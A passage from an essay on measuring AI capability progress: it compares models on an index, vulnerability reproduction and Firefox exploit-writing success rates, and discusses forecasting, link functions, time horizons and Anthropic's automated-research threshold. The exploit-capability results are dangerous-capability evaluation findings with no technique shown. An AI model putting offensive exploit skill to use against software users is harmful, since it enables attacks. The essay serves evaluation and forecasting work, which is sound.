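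| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities | 73% | 79% | 83% |
| Steps towards a browser-engine exploit (of 16) | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 35% | 69% | 87% |
| Firefox: complete working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 71% |

Mythos Preview was 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on the index, or about four months of progress at the old pace. Its lead in reproducing vulnerabilities was also modest. But it wrote complete Firefox exploits about 60 times as often. An attacker has to design an exploit as well as find a weakness, and Epoch AI also found that the model had a large lead in exploit design.

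The exploit results look less erratic when the index's link function converts them to units of capability. On that scale, the success rate for complete exploits rose about nine times as steeply with general capability as the rate for reproducing vulnerabilities. Extending the S-shaped curve from the two Opus models' results alone would have predicted about 86% for Mythos Preview, while extending a straight line through the same two percentages would have predicted 24%. The actual figure was 71%, so the S-shaped curve was closer, although two points are a weak basis for any forecast.

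Nobody could have made that forecast before April, because Mythos Preview came before both Opus models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released earlier, produced no complete exploits in 250 attempts, and zeros do not show how steeply a score will rise once it starts rising. The partial scores would have helped more, because Sonnet 4.6 gained at least partial control in 9% of its attempts. That showed complete exploits might be getting closer, but not how close they were.

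The same distinction applies to Todd's forecast for FrontierMath. On the hardest tier, Epoch AI lists 27% for Opus 4.6 and 59% for GPT-5.4, which came out a month later, and the best score has since reached 100%. The two models were only four points apart on the general index, so the FrontierMath score depended heavily on how good a particular developer's models were at mathematics. Todd could therefore have forecast general progress correctly and still missed the result by a wide margin.

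A skill can also decline while general capability rises. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Opus 4.7 averaged a 51-fold speedup, but Opus 4.8, which scored higher on the index, averaged only 33-fold. Opus 4.8's best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, but it usually stopped after a single round of further improvements, so its lower average came mostly from stopping too early.

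Mythos 5.1 was close to the existing trend on Anthropic's index, but METR found that the model's result in a competition to train a language model quickly was consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills. Calling the model "on trend" would therefore be misleading about the competition. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks like this one. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and on judging arguments.

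A forecaster who misjudged the pace of general AI progress should revise the dates for everything that depends on it. If models improve unexpectedly only at exploit writing, that is little reason to expect self-replication sooner, unless a lack of the same skill is also holding self-replication back. Evaluators can guard against surprises in a single skill by testing it directly, with tasks easy enough that current models sometimes succeed.

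### Units without a fixed size

All these comparisons assume that a point on the index, or an hour of time horizon, always represents the same amount of capability. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Degrees Celsius do have it, since a rise from 20 to 30 is the same change in temperature as a rise from 30 to 40. But a student whose mathematics exam score rises from 40% to 60% has not necessarily become 50% better at mathematics, or improved as much as one who goes from 60% to 80%. If the units are unequal, the size of a jump is not well defined.

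The Epoch Capabilities Index converts percentages into units of capability, but this does not fully solve the problem, because the size of a jump in those units depends on the link function, the curve that relates capability to score. With the usual S-shaped curve and a slope of 1, the step from 50% to 88% is twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. With a straight line, it would be only 1.65 times as large. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores about as well, and they would keep most models in the same order but change the distances between them.

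The index also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark's curve could rise in its own way, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Even a perfectly measured scale would describe success at answering benchmark questions, and equal gains on it could correspond to unequal gains in the abilities people care about.

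The choice among ordinary link functions probably matters little for broad trends. Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index scores and their ranks, so graphs of the two look much the same. The choice matters more when a decision depends on a precise ratio. If points near the top of Anthropic's index represented 10% more capability than points lower down, the lower estimate of the acceleration would rise from 1.86 to 2.05. It would then exceed the doubling that Anthropic uses as a warning sign, with no change in the models or their test scores.

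Time horizons seem more concrete because they are measured in hours of human work. After METR's correction in March, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 53 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. The horizon grew by just over seven hours in less than three months, more than it had grown in all earlier AI development.

On a logarithmic scale, the same update looks ordinary, at 1.3 doublings compared with 6.4 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lewis found that each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, so the update corresponds to about 8 points. All of these descriptions are correct. When a quantity more than doubles in one step, that step is larger on a linear scale than all the previous growth combined, however regular the doublings are.

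Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may have more to do with how long tasks take people than with how AI improves. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to multiply. A less able person takes several times as long to do the same task, as METR's contractors did when working on METR's code. If the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon. On this view, the logarithmic graph shows AI's improvement more accurately. The linear graph may still be more useful to an employer, who pays for work by the hour.

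Unequal units could also explain part of the faster progress since 2024. According to Lewis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, so the same improvement changes the score more. Similarly, progress on METR's suite speeds up roughly where the single-decision tasks end and the longer ones begin. Long tasks separate models more sharply, as the chain formula implies. The index and the time horizon may therefore both show the acceleration partly because both switched to more sensitive tests at about the same time.

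This weakens the evidence from 2025 and 2026 that the pace really changed, because more sensitive tests would also produce fast growth on the longer tasks. Lewis does not regard the explanation as proved. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, is some evidence for it. A direct test would compare the progress of models from before and after 2024, using only tasks that separate the models in both groups equally well.

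### Comparisons that do not need equal units

Changing a test's scale does not change how models rank, as long as scores stay in the same order. If Mythos Preview beats Opus 4.6 on a test, it does so whether the axis shows percentages, index points or doublings. The time one model takes to match another does not change either. The AI Security Institute found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks about four months after Opus 4.6 came out, and that delay would be the same on any of these scales.

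A forecast range stated in advance also doesn't depend on the scale. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is the same forecast as a range of about 1.6 to 3 doublings from Opus 4.5, so any result falls inside both or outside both. The scale does matter when someone forecasts with a straight line, because a line through hours and a line through doublings give different predictions. METR's horizons have stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years at a time, whereas a straight line through the hours would soon have been far too low. That is a good reason to forecast in doublings, even if a doubling is not a fixed amount of capability.

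Lewis's objection is weakest where the score is an outcome that matters in itself. Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 did not, and that difference does not depend on the choice of scale. Success rates on a defined task also have a practical meaning, since a rise from 1% to 71% gives an attacker 70 more working exploits in every 100 attempts. The figures do not measure how much better the model has become at hacking in general, and they still depend on the token budget and the number of attempts.

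Natural units also make forecast errors easier to compare. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. That error can be measured in dollars and months, while the 62-point error on FrontierMath can be measured only on that benchmark's own scale.

Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met under either of two conditions. The first is that AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic interprets as a sustained doubling of the pace. Measuring that pace on the index requires units of equal size. The second is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This condition does not depend on the scale because it describes an outcome, but Anthropic judges it mainly from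 its staff's daily experience with the models, which outsiders cannot check.
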